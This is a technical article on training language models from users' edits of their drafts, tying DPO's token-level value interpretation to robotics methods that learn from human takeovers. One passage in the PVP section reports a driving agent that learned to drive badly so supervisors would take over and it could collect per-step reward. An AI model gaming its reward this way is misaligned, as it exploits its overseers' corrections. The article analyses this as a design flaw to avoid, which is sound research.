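# Human edits of language model outputs as a value signal for training

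## What an edit is and what a value function is

A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People often correct its drafts before using them. For example, clinicians fix draft notes and programmers fix suggested code. The software can store each draft with its corrected version, and developers can train the model on these pairs. What the model learns from them depends on what a correction implies about the words it replaced, and researchers disagree about this.

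A model drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday at 3 pm", and the user changes Tuesday to Thursday. The same draft and correction could arise in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained a message that put the meeting on Thursday, and a better model would have avoided the mistake. In the second, the prompt mentioned a meeting at 3 pm but no day. Only the user knew the day, so the model guessed, and no model could have found the day in that prompt.

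Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, make this distinction for clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes. They call an edit grounded when the model's input supports the change, and ungrounded when the change rests on something outside that input. An ungrounded edit can still be accurate, since the doctor may remember a conversation that nobody recorded. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a corpus of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one ungrounded edit. The corpus comes from a single medical-scribing product, and the share in office email could be quite different, but such edits are clearly not rare.

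### Correction pairs and annotators' choices

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses x for the prompt and anything else the model can see, y for the draft, and y′ for the edited text. The triple (x, y, y′) is a correction pair, in which y′ is treated as the better text. If the user leaves the draft alone, y′ = y, which the paper calls an empty edit. The size of an edit is usually measured by its edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns y into y′. Counting each word as one token, the meeting example has an edit distance of 1, and an empty edit has a distance of 0.

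Real logs don't always contain one clear y′ for each draft. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs for *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, from 1,141 programmers who had accepted a model's code. The code kept changing after acceptance, with a median of four saved snapshots per completion, so whoever builds the training set has to decide which snapshot counts as y′. Programmers also abandoned 31% of the completions within the first 15 minutes. A deletion shows that the draft was unwanted but doesn't supply better text. An empty edit is ambiguous, because the draft may have been right or the user may not have looked closely.

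Human feedback more often comes from paid annotators who compare finished answers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank its models' answers. The rankings used for training covered about 33,000 prompts. Later projects added checks on the annotators. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people independently grade each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. The project keeps the three grades that agree most and excludes the pair if even those differ widely.

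An edit differs from such a comparison in who wrote the two texts. An annotator normally sees two answers that the model produced. In a correction pair, the model wrote only the draft, and the user wrote or at least finished the alternative, which may be something the model would almost never produce. Misra and colleagues stress this difference because much of the theory of preference training assumes that both texts are independent samples from one model.

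The person's purpose also differs. The annotator's job is to judge, while the user has an email to send. Misra and colleagues expect edits of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result. That seems fair, but a user also stops editing once the email is good enough, and Misra and colleagues allow that the edited text may still be far from the best one. Usually no one else reviews the edit, so if the user had misremembered the day, the log would show a right answer changed to a wrong one, with nothing to mark it as a mistake.

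The contrast is not absolute. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators ranked two answers and, for part of the data, improved the one they preferred by rewriting it or prompting the model to revise it. This produced three texts, with the edited answer ranked above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Some of those edits were written by a person, like a user's correction, but the annotators did not need the edited text for their own use.

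### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies it to text by treating writing as a series of choices, one per token. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Taking the action always appends that token to the text, whereas a robot's action can have an unexpected result because its wheels slip. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, which for a language model is the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. A reward is a number attached to an action in a state. For text, it often comes only at the end, as one score for the whole answer.

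Suppose, in the stated-day version, that the model has written "The meeting is on" and must pick the next word. Let the reward be 1 if the user can send the finished sentence unchanged, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that once the model has written "Thursday", it goes on to get the time right nine times in ten. With invented probabilities for the next word, the quantities come out like this:

| Next word | Probability under the policy | Q | Advantage |
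|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Thursday | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.63 |
| Any other word | 0.1 | 0 | −0.27 |

The Q-function gives the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. "Thursday" has a Q of 0.9 because the model may still spoil the sentence with a wrong time. The state value V is the average of the Q values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that word, which here gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Both Q and V are value functions. The advantage is Q minus V, which measures how much better a word is than the model's average choice from the same point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) applies these textbook definitions to language models, with later rewards counting as much as early ones.

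After "The meeting is on Thursday", the state has a value of 0.9, and adding the obvious next word, "at", leaves it at about 0.9. So "at" has an advantage near zero even though it belongs to a good sentence. After "Tuesday", the state's value is zero, and no later word can raise it. Working out that the day decided the outcome, given only a single score for the whole sentence, is the problem of credit assignment. Edits are appealing partly because the user seems to have solved this problem already by changing one word and leaving the rest.

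In the private-day version, suppose that, given the prompt, the meeting is equally likely to fall on any of the five weekdays. Every weekday then has a Q of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the policy always picks some weekday, V is also 0.18, and every day has an advantage of zero. "Thursday" was right for this user, but given what the model could see, it was no better a choice than "Tuesday". Many users would rather have had a blank to fill in than a wrong day, but the reward in this example scores both at 0, so the value function doesn't reflect that preference.

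### From a preference to a training loss

Nobody types a reward into a writing assistant. A common way to get from human choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(y′ is preferred to y) = σ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) )

Here r is the unknown reward for a whole answer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

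The Bradley-Terry model was made for choices between two options on offer, and an edit is not such a choice. To apply the model to edits, Misra and colleagues make an assumption about how often users would change the Tuesday sentence to the Thursday one, relative to how often they would do the reverse. They assume that this ratio equals the probability an ideal policy would give the Thursday sentence divided by the probability it would give the Tuesday one. Correction pairs then follow a Bradley-Terry pattern. The assumption concerns how users behave in aggregate, so no single correction can test it.

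Training also needs a reference model, written π_ref, which is a fixed copy of the model as it stood before this round of training. In the setting of Misra and colleagues, this model also generated the drafts. The usual objective is to earn high reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a number β sets how large the penalty is. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward estimates are accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

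Two losses recur in work on edits. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Writing π for the model in training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a correction pair uses

L_SFT = −log π(y′ | x)

which is the sum, over the tokens of the edited text, of minus the log of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT rewards the model for finding the edited text likely. The draft does not appear in the formula, and "The" and "at" carry the same weight as "Thursday".

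Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, uses both texts. Define the implicit reward of a text as

r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

so that a text scores above zero if the model in training finds it likelier than the reference model does. The loss is then

L_DPO = −log σ( r̂(x, y′) − r̂(x, y) )

DPO rewards the model for making the edited text more likely, relative to the draft, than it was in the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the reference model finds the Tuesday sentence twice as likely as the Thursday one, and training reverses those odds. With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is now 0.14 and the loss is about 0.63. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two sentences, it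 would fall by the same amount if both became less likely, as long as the odds still reversed. Training gives the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order, but within any one text it gives every token the same weight, as Wang and colleagues point out.

When an edit is empty (y′ = y), SFT trains the model to produce the unchanged draft, but DPO provides no training signal. The two implicit rewards in the DPO loss cancel whatever the model does, so the loss stays at log 2.

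### Three readings of the same edit

Both losses leave open what the correction meant. On the value view, the edit labels Thursday as a good choice and Tuesday as a bad one in the same state. On the imitation view, the edited sentence is the text the model should have written, and training should make the model copy it. On the inference view, the edit is evidence of a reason, which the model has to work out before the edit is of much use. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) take the inference view in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They conjecture that a hidden preference, such as a liking for bullet points, drives a user's edits and that plain language can describe it.

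The most direct precedent for the value view is in robotics. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) train driving agents under a human supervisor who can take over, and they assign a value of +1 to what the human does and −1 to what the agent was about to do. A takeover is much like an edit, because in both a person replaces the model's action with one they prefer in the same state. In work on language models, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO already amounts to a Q-function over tokens. Neither group worked with users' corrections of text, so applying their results to a correction pair means combining two separate lines of research. A supervisor takes over while the car is moving and can still affect what happens next, whereas a user who changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" has the whole sentence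 in front of them. It is unclear whether methods that learn values from takeovers still work when the correction comes after the text is finished.

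## How robots learn values from human takeovers

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) trains an agent from human takeovers, without a reward function. Peng and colleagues first presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and a later copy of the paper is dated 2025. They distrust hand-written rewards because these may not fully express what people want, and an agent trained on them can learn undesired behaviour. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the standard reward gives points for distance and speed, adds 10 for reaching the destination, and subtracts 5 for leaving the road. An agent could score well on this reward and still drive in a way that passengers would not accept.

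### Two buffers and two labels

A person watches the agent drive and holds down a button to take over. At every step the agent proposes an action, such as a steering angle and throttle level. If the person isn't holding the button, the car carries out that action, and the software stores the state, the action and the next state in a novice buffer. If the person is holding it, the car follows the person's action instead, and the software stores the state, both actions and the next state in a human buffer. The human buffer therefore includes the agent's overridden action, but not the state it would have led to.

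A neural network estimates the Q-function. For each entry in the human buffer, the +1 and −1 labels serve as targets for the values of the human's action, a_h, and the agent's overridden action, a_n:

L_PV = ( Q(s, a_h) − 1 )² + ( Q(s, a_n) + 1 )²

These are proxy values, because they come from what the person did and no one has measured a return.

The steps in the novice buffer have no labels. PVP fills them in with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates the value of one step from the estimated value of the next:

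L_TD = ( Q(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )²

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The discount γ is 0.99, so a value shrinks by 1% with each step it propagates. Q̂ is a copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady. PVP leaves out the current step's reward, which ordinary TD learning adds to the target.

The full loss is L_PV + L_TD, where the TD term covers both buffers. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest Q-value. A Q-function equal to zero everywhere would make the TD term zero, so any nonzero values must ultimately come from human labels.

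Takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, so the stored data soon contains much more of the agent's driving than the human's. PVP therefore draws half of each training batch from the human's buffer and half from the agent's. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away from a standstill, which takes up only a moment of each episode. Without balanced sampling, the agent sometimes failed to learn this even after several human demonstrations.

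### A small case by hand

Suppose the agent drives the car from state s₀ to state s₁₀, where it steers toward a barrier and the person takes over. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a table hold a separate value for every action in every state, so changing one entry doesn't change the others.

In s₁₀ the human's action has a value of +1 and the agent's has −1. The agent's action in s₉ led to s₁₀, so its target is 0.99 × max(+1, −1) = 0.99. The action in s₈ gets 0.99² ≈ 0.98, and the action in s₀, ten moves before the takeover, gets 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

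The −1 in s₁₀ doesn't affect the values of earlier states, because the update uses only the best action in the next state, and in s₁₀ that is the human's action as long as it scores +1. This is reasonable if the agent can still recover in s₁₀ by doing what the person did, but less so if the mistake came earlier. For example, the car may have entered the bend too fast at s₉, and the table still gives that action 0.99.

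A neural network complicates this somewhat. Similar states share parameters, so a −1 can lower the value of a similar action elsewhere. TD3, the base algorithm that Peng and colleagues use for continuous steering, also uses its own policy's action in place of the maximum, so a −1 can enter the target until the policy has moved toward the human's action. But neither effect reliably assigns blame to an earlier step.

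### Why human control earns no reward

Peng and colleagues explain why a more obvious scheme fails. That scheme would run ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each agent action the human overrode. A temporal-difference (TD) update needs the next state, but the car never reached the state that the overridden action would have led to. Replaying the action to find out could cause the crash that the person prevented. The −1 is therefore unusable, which leaves only the +1 for human actions.

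In a preliminary experiment, reported without figures, the agent learned nothing useful however much the person intervened. It could collect reward by driving badly, because the person then took over and each step of human control gave a reward of +1. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanent human control would give a total reward of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100, whereas an agent that drove well by itself would get none.

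A label of +1 works differently because it is a target for the value itself and doesn't accumulate. The agent in the table above still prefers routes through states where a person once took over, since value comes only from those states. But when it reaches one, it now chooses the human's action, so the person has no reason to intervene.

### What the driving experiments found

Five college students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised the agents. In the MetaDrive simulator, the students trained the agents on 50 road scenes, and Peng and colleagues then tested the agents without human help on 50 others. In CARLA, a second simulator, training and testing used the same town. The table shows the share of test drives that reached the destination.

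| Training method | MetaDrive, 40,000–45,000 steps | CARLA, 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.857 | 0.73 |
| Best other human-in-the-loop method | 0.465 | 0.60 |
| PVP without TD learning | 0.220 | – |
| PVP without balanced sampling | – | 0.33 |
| PVP without the agent's own data | – | 0.33 |
| PVP with unbounded values | – | 0.266 |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 0.755 | 0.467 |

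Of the methods compared with PVP, Intervention Weighted Regression did best in both simulators. It imitates people's actions but does not discourage the agent's actions that they overrode. TD3 with the simulator's reward and no human help reached 0.70 in MetaDrive, but it took a million steps. PVP still required a lot of work from its supervisors, who were in control for 37% of the training steps.

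The row on unbounded values needs some algebra. Multiplying out the label loss gives

L_PV = 2( Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h) ) + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2

Without the squares, the loss keeps falling as the two values move further apart, so training pushes them apart without end. This objective is close to that of conservative Q-learning, an older method for learning from stored data. The version that used it scored 0.266. Its values grew so large that the gap between good and bad actions became hard to make out, and it reinforced people's most extreme movements without limit.

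A comparison of input devices fits that explanation. HACO, an earlier method without the squared terms, succeeded in 36% of MetaDrive tests when people used a steering wheel and 14% with a keyboard. It never succeeded with a gamepad, where people tend to push the stick all the way. PVP succeeded in 81% to 92% of tests, depending on the device.

These results rest on few human runs. Peng and colleagues give a standard deviation wherever they repeated an experiment. They give none for the competing human-in-the-loop methods or the altered versions of PVP, which suggests a single run each. They also report the best checkpoint from each run, which makes every method look better, especially an unstable one. The drop from 0.857 to 0.220 without TD learning is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0.33 and 0.266 in CARLA could easily be.

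PVP also assumes that people always demonstrate the right action. Peng and colleagues say that poor demonstrations damage learning and refer to an appendix for support, but the appendix contains no experiment with poor supervisors. It proves a limit on how often the car violates the person's intentions during training:

discounted violations ≤ ( κ + εψ ) / ( 1 − γ )

Here κ is the chance that the person misses a bad action, ε is the chance that the person's own action is bad, and ψ is the share of steps under human control. If κ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and ψ is 0.37, the limit is about 1.7. The theorem covers how safe the car is while someone is watching it, not what the agent learns from a bad correction.

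### Predicting where a mistake leads

PVP carries value backward from a takeover, while *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) carries the correction forward. Once a second, the agent proposes an action, and the software predicts where the car would go if the agent repeated that action for ten steps. The supervisor sees the predicted path on a screen and takes over if it leads to trouble.

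The takeover then produces two kinds of data. The software stores the human's action in the actual state, for the policy to imitate. It also takes the first few predicted states and records, in each, that the human's action is better than the agent's. For a predicted state s̃ and an actual state s, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) ) − log π(a_h | s)

The first term is a preference loss, much like DPO without the reference model, and the second is a standard imitation loss. Training updates the policy directly, without learning a Q-function.

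The pairs in the predicted states involve some guesswork, because the person steered left in the current state and never said whether the same turn would be right four steps later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects a trade-off. Using more predicted states brings the training data closer to what the agent will meet on its own, but makes the person's correction less likely to be right in those states. In MetaDrive, the success rate was highest with four predicted states and fell with many more.

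With real supervisors and 10,000 steps in MetaDrive, the method succeeded in 76% of tests and PVP in 46%. People were in control for 2,900 steps instead of 4,900. (PVP's earlier 0.857 came after 40,000 steps, so the lower figure is not a failed replication.)

Cai and colleagues also replaced the human with a trained driving program that followed the same takeover rule for every method, which removed differences in people's timing. Predictive preference learning then reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 0.56 after 10,000. It also beat PVP on two simulated robot-arm tasks, scoring 0.80 to 0.58 at wiping a table and 0.51 to 0.35 at fitting a ring over a peg. Cai and colleagues trained each method five times, so their evidence is stronger than that from PVP's ablations, which used single runs, although both papers come from the same laboratory.

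Further tests with the driving program measured what each action in a pair contributes. The complete method scored 0.81 in these tests. Replacing the agent's rejected action with a random one reduced the score to 0.38, and replacing the human's action reduced it to 0.45. Imitating the human's action in the predicted states, with no rejected action, scored 0.36. The agent's rejected action seems to help more than a random one because it is the mistake the agent was about to make.

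The preference loss was also not enough on its own. The score was 0.04 without the imitation term and 0.42 without the preference term. Like PVP's label loss without the squares, the preference term depends only on a difference and can keep pushing the two actions apart. Cai and colleagues credit the imitation term with keeping the policy close to the expert's actions. Using DPO for the preference term worked about as well, scoring 0.80, but required a reference policy already trained to imitate 10,000 expert steps.

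These results support spreading a correction beyond the state where it happened and labelling both actions. They give less support to the idea that an agent needs a value function, since the stronger method doesn't have one.

### Real robots and imperfect people

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) later moved PVP from simulators to physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. They kept its labels and TD loss and added an imitation term to the policy's training. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each learned from about 2,000 steps, roughly seven minutes of supervision, in sessions of under 15 minutes. In a corridor, the trained robot avoided a moving person in 90% of 20 trials, compared with 45% for a robot trained only to imitate a similar amount of human driving. The four-legged robot also succeeded every time it had to follow someone who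 turned sharply, a situation it had not seen in training, while the imitation-only robot failed every time.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value labels. A person who takes over also shows the robot how to get out of situations that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain, which could explain much of the gain. In a simulated comparison repeated eight times, with a driving program as the expert, the new version needed less expert control than PVP itself.

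Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) pose the most serious challenge to PVP's assumptions in *Q-OIL*. They recorded eight people, all familiar with remote-controlled robots, supervising a simulated arm on three tasks. To check these people's corrections, the researchers had trained a reference Q-function for each task from its true reward.

By that measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical human correction, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best available action. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal. If PVP had labelled these data, between 30% and 48% of its pairs would not have favoured the better action.

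The reference values may slightly underrate the participants' corrections. A robot can often grasp an object from either side, and a Q-function trained around one grasp may undervalue the first moves of the other. Teegavarapu and colleagues think that differences in strategy explain part of the disagreement between people and the finished policy. Even so, these figures make it hard to treat a correction as proof of quality.

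People tended to take over when progress had stalled over the preceding steps. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good, relative to the best available, as its actions at other times. A rule based on recent progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the current action, though only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted actually occurred. This timing is a problem for PVP, which would assign −1 to whatever the robot was doing when the person took over. The earlier steps that caused the delay would get nearly +1, because the maximum in the update passes only the good label back to them.

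Q-OIL, the proposed method, adds a reward bonus to human-controlled steps and uses two Q-functions to keep that bonus from opening the takeover loophole. The first learns only from the task's true reward and supplies the value of the next state in every update. The second adds the bonus and guides the policy. The bonus therefore raises the value of the step where the person acted, but not the values of earlier steps.

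When an agent used a single Q-function on a small grid, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and it got stuck before reaching the goal. In simulated arm tasks, performance with a single Q-function also got worse as the bonus grew, while performance with two Q-functions stayed steady across a fiftyfold range of bonuses.

Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% above those of competing methods. They compared their method with PVP in simulation, where a program played the human, but not in their trial with four real supervisors.

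PVP has no task reward to pass back, so removing TD learning ruined it: without the spread of human labels, its unsupervised driving would have no values at all. Letting the human bonus spread ruined Q-OIL, which has a true reward for finishing the task that can spread back instead. Spreading approval from a correction therefore looks like a second-best choice for cases where nobody can measure success.

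Other robot training methods also don't assume that people are always right. The method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average human action in each state and how much human actions vary there. The robot's action may differ from the average by no more than a constant times that variation, so the robot must copy people closely where they act consistently and can rely more on the task reward elsewhere. On real robots, this at least halved the time needed to reach a 90% success rate, compared with a leading method that mixes human and robot data without such a rule. The rule can still make the robot copy a bad habit if people share it.

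*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* treats both the corrections and the reward function as possibly wrong and learns from the two together.

In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned value function does part of the supervisor's job. When the recent trend in value suggests trouble, the software overrides the robot with a recovery movement, and a person steps in only if that fails. Monitoring the trend fits the finding that people react to stalled progress. A policy trained only to imitate couldn't provide values to monitor in this way.

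### Four lessons to test on text

The robot studies suggest four rules for learning from corrections, each of which has a counterpart for a language model.

1. Label both sides of a correction. In the meeting example, that means "Tuesday" as well as "Thursday". The draft supplies the kind of negative example that helped most in the driving tests, an action the model itself was about to take.
2. Keep the labels bounded. At some point training should stop pushing the two words apart, even if a wider gap would still reduce the loss.
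3. Spread the labels to uncorrected steps. Between takeovers a driving agent drives by itself, and value can travel back through those steps. For text, the nearest equivalents are the words before the edit and drafts that nobody changed, and it is not obvious that value can reach them in the same way.
4. Trust that corrections show what the person wants. PVP depends on this completely, and the later robot studies found it the least reliable of the four. A person editing an email has more time to think than someone grabbing a steering wheel, but may also know things that the model had no way of knowing.

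## The case that an edit teaches a language model a value function

In PVP, the researchers chose the labels +1 and −1, and a separate network learned to predict them. On the value view of text edits, a language model trained with DPO needs neither labels nor a second network, because its own token probabilities already amount to a value function, which each correction pair adjusts. *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, supports this view with a derivation that combines two standard results using little more than logarithms.

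### From token rewards to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the usual training objective, with its penalty for leaving the reference model, and gives each token its own reward r. Let π_opt be the policy that does best on this objective, and let Q and V now stand for its value functions. Because of the penalty, π_opt doesn't always pick the token with the highest Q. It spreads its choices according to

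π_opt(a | s) = exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

where the sum runs over every possible next token a. V is no longer the plain average from the earlier example. It is a "soft" maximum, which approaches the highest Q as β shrinks, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A language model uses the same formula to turn its raw scores for the next token, called logits, into probabilities. The logits can therefore serve as Q-values, apart from the factor β.

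The second standard result is the Bellman equation, which links the value of a token to the value of what can follow it. If s′ is the text after adding token a, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

with V equal to zero once the text is finished. The middle term comes from the penalty, and it gives a token that the reference model finds unlikely a lower Q from the outset.

Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives β log π_opt(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the Bellman equation for Q and moving the reference term to the left gives

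β log [ π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token. The right side is its advantage: the reward it earns now, plus the change in what the model can expect later. (This advantage leaves the reference term out of Q, as *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does from the start. The logits correspond to the version of Q that includes it.)

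Adding this equation up over a whole answer removes most of the values. The V(s′) of one token is the V(s) of the next, so each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value at the end is zero, which leaves

total reward = V(s₀) + Σ β log [ π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

In the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the difference in total reward between the edited text and the draft. Both texts start from the same prompt, s₀, so V(s₀) cancels, leaving log-ratios and no explicit reward or value. Replacing the unknown π_opt with the model being trained and maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss. The original derivation of DPO reached the same loss by treating the whole answer as a single action, so it did not interpret the terms for individual tokens.

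The meeting example shows what these terms look like when training has fully succeeded. Let β be 1, and let the reward be 1 if the sentence names Thursday and 0 otherwise, whatever the other words are. V is then 1 after "Thursday" and 0 after any other day. Treating all other words as one, the values at the point where the model picks the day are:

| Next word | Reference probability | Q | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
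|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.538 | +0.58 |
| Tuesday | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.396 | −0.42 |
| Any other word | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.066 | −0.42 |

V is 0.42 before the choice. "Thursday" raises it to 1, a gain of 0.58, and "Tuesday" lowers it to 0, a loss of 0.42. Their implicit rewards differ by 1, which is the true difference in reward. Every later word has an implicit reward of zero because it doesn't affect the outcome. So in the ideal case, the credit goes to the word that the user changed.

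*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the same structure holds by working backwards from the last token. The value of the finished text is its reward, and the value of each partial text is a soft average, under the reference model, of the values of the texts one token longer.

### What the algebra proves

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one. Rearranging the Bellman equation recovers the reward from a Q-function. To show that different rewards have different Q-functions, suppose two different rewards had the same one. Moving backwards from the end of a finished text, we reach a first token on which the rewards disagree. They agree about everything that could follow, so V(s′) is the same under both, and the Q-values of that token must differ, which contradicts the assumption. The argument requires that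 the model never return to an earlier state, which holds for text because each token makes it longer. The proof therefore doesn't cover tasks where states can repeat, such as a robot driving in a circle.

As Rafailov and colleagues note, every language model's logits are therefore an optimal Q-function for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. This is true even of a model that has never seen a human preference, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned what users value. DPO fits the model to recorded preferences, and so selects a reward that agrees with them.

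*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) extends the result to SFT, where the logits are also, up to a number that depends only on the state, a Q-function for a reward that the model learns implicitly. Training a model to copy the edited text therefore also teaches it a value function in this formal sense. The theorem can't settle the dispute between the value view and the imitation view, because it applies equally to both.

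Preferences also leave part of the reward open. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each partial text, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called reward shaping. Over a whole answer, the Φ terms cancel as the values did. If Φ is zero for finished texts, the total reward for every answer to the same prompt changes by the same amount, so comparisons between those answers stay the same.

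For example, one reward might give 1 at the final word if the day is right, and another might give 1 as soon as the model writes "Thursday". Setting Φ to 1 for unfinished texts that contain "Thursday", and to 0 everywhere else, turns the first reward into the second. We can't distinguish the two from any number of preferences between finished sentences. Similarly, adding the same number to all the logits in one state changes the Q-values, and hence the reward, but not the probabilities.

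DPO resolves the ambiguity by always expressing the reward as an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any token-level reward has an equivalent in this form, with the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences. The form also helps locate a mistake, because it assigns the loss in expected reward to the word where it occurred.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, repeat the derivation and make explicit one of its assumptions, that the reward for an answer is the sum of the rewards for its tokens. This assumption rules out little mathematically, since the whole reward could be assigned to the last token. The data requirement is more demanding, as both groups note that how closely the fitted token rewards match the true ones depends on the training data.

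### A correction, term by term

In a correction pair, the words before the first change have the same contexts in both texts, so their terms in the DPO loss cancel exactly. Terms for words after the change may not cancel, even if the words are the same, because their contexts differ. If one text begins "The meeting is on Thursday at" and the other "The meeting is on Tuesday at", the terms for "The meeting is on" cancel, but the model can assign "at" different probabilities after "Thursday" and "Tuesday".

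Suppose the reference model gave "Thursday" a probability of 0.2 and "Tuesday" 0.6, and training has moved them to 0.66 and 0.27. The logarithms of the two ratios are about +1.2 and −0.8. Suppose also that the log-ratios for "at 3 pm" add up to +0.1 after "Thursday" and −0.1 after "Tuesday". With β at 0.1, the difference in implicit reward, or margin, is made up as follows:

| Part of the sentence | Log-ratio in the edited text | Log-ratio in the draft | Contribution to the margin |
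|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on | same as draft | same as edit | 0 |
| Thursday / Tuesday | +1.2 | −0.8 | 0.20 |
| at 3 pm | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

The margin is 0.22, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.555 that the edited text is preferred. The loss is −log 0.555, or about 0.589, down from log 2 (about 0.693) before training.

The next training step raises the log-probability of every token in the edited text and lowers that of every token in the draft, all with the same strength, proportional to 1 − 0.555. These effects cancel for the shared opening, so the pair gives no direct signal there, although the probabilities of those words can still shift because the model uses the same parameters throughout. The effects don't cancel for "at 3 pm", which training makes more likely after "Thursday" and less likely after "Tuesday", even though the user didn't object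 to it in either place.

A single pair also can't determine how the margin divides between the words. If "Thursday" had a log-ratio of +0.3 and "at 3 pm" had +1.0, the margin and the loss would be the same. Other data, such as pairs in which "at 3 pm" follows a day that nobody corrected, could separate the words' contributions. Whether trained models credit the corrected words is therefore an empirical question.

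When an edit contains more than one change, only the first compares two actions from the same state. If the user had also changed 3 pm to 4 pm, "4" would follow "Thursday at" in the edited text, while "3" would follow "Tuesday at" in the draft. These choices are made in different states, so a difference between them partly reflects the states.

The derivation also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a log of edits can violate this assumption because of which drafts it contains. In the private-day version of the example, a model that always writes "Tuesday" is right one time in five. When it is right, the user leaves the draft unchanged, and an empty edit gives DPO no signal. "Tuesday" therefore loses every comparison that DPO can learn from, and training lowers its implicit reward, even though it was as good a guess as any other day. Drafts that varied evenly over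 the five days would remove the bias, because "Tuesday" would then win some comparisons.

### The parallel with takeovers

At the first changed word, the link to PVP is close. Since β log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and both words share the same state, V cancels:

β log π(Thursday | s) − β log π(Tuesday | s) = Q(s, Thursday) − Q(s, Tuesday)

DPO subtracts the same quantity for the reference model, which stays fixed during training. Training can therefore change only the Q-value of the user's word minus the Q-value of the model's word, or Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a_n) in the notation for takeovers. Peng and colleagues' label loss contains the same difference once the squares are multiplied out. Both methods raise the value of the corrected action and lower that of the rejected one in the same state.

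PVP's loss still differs from DPO's because its squares stop the two values at a gap of 2. DPO's pull falls to about a quarter of its initial strength at a margin of 2 and never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, reaching a margin of 2 through the changed word alone would mean multiplying the odds of "Thursday" over "Tuesday" by nearly 500 million, so DPO has no practical stopping point for a single pair. DPO also has no counterpart to PVP's TD step.

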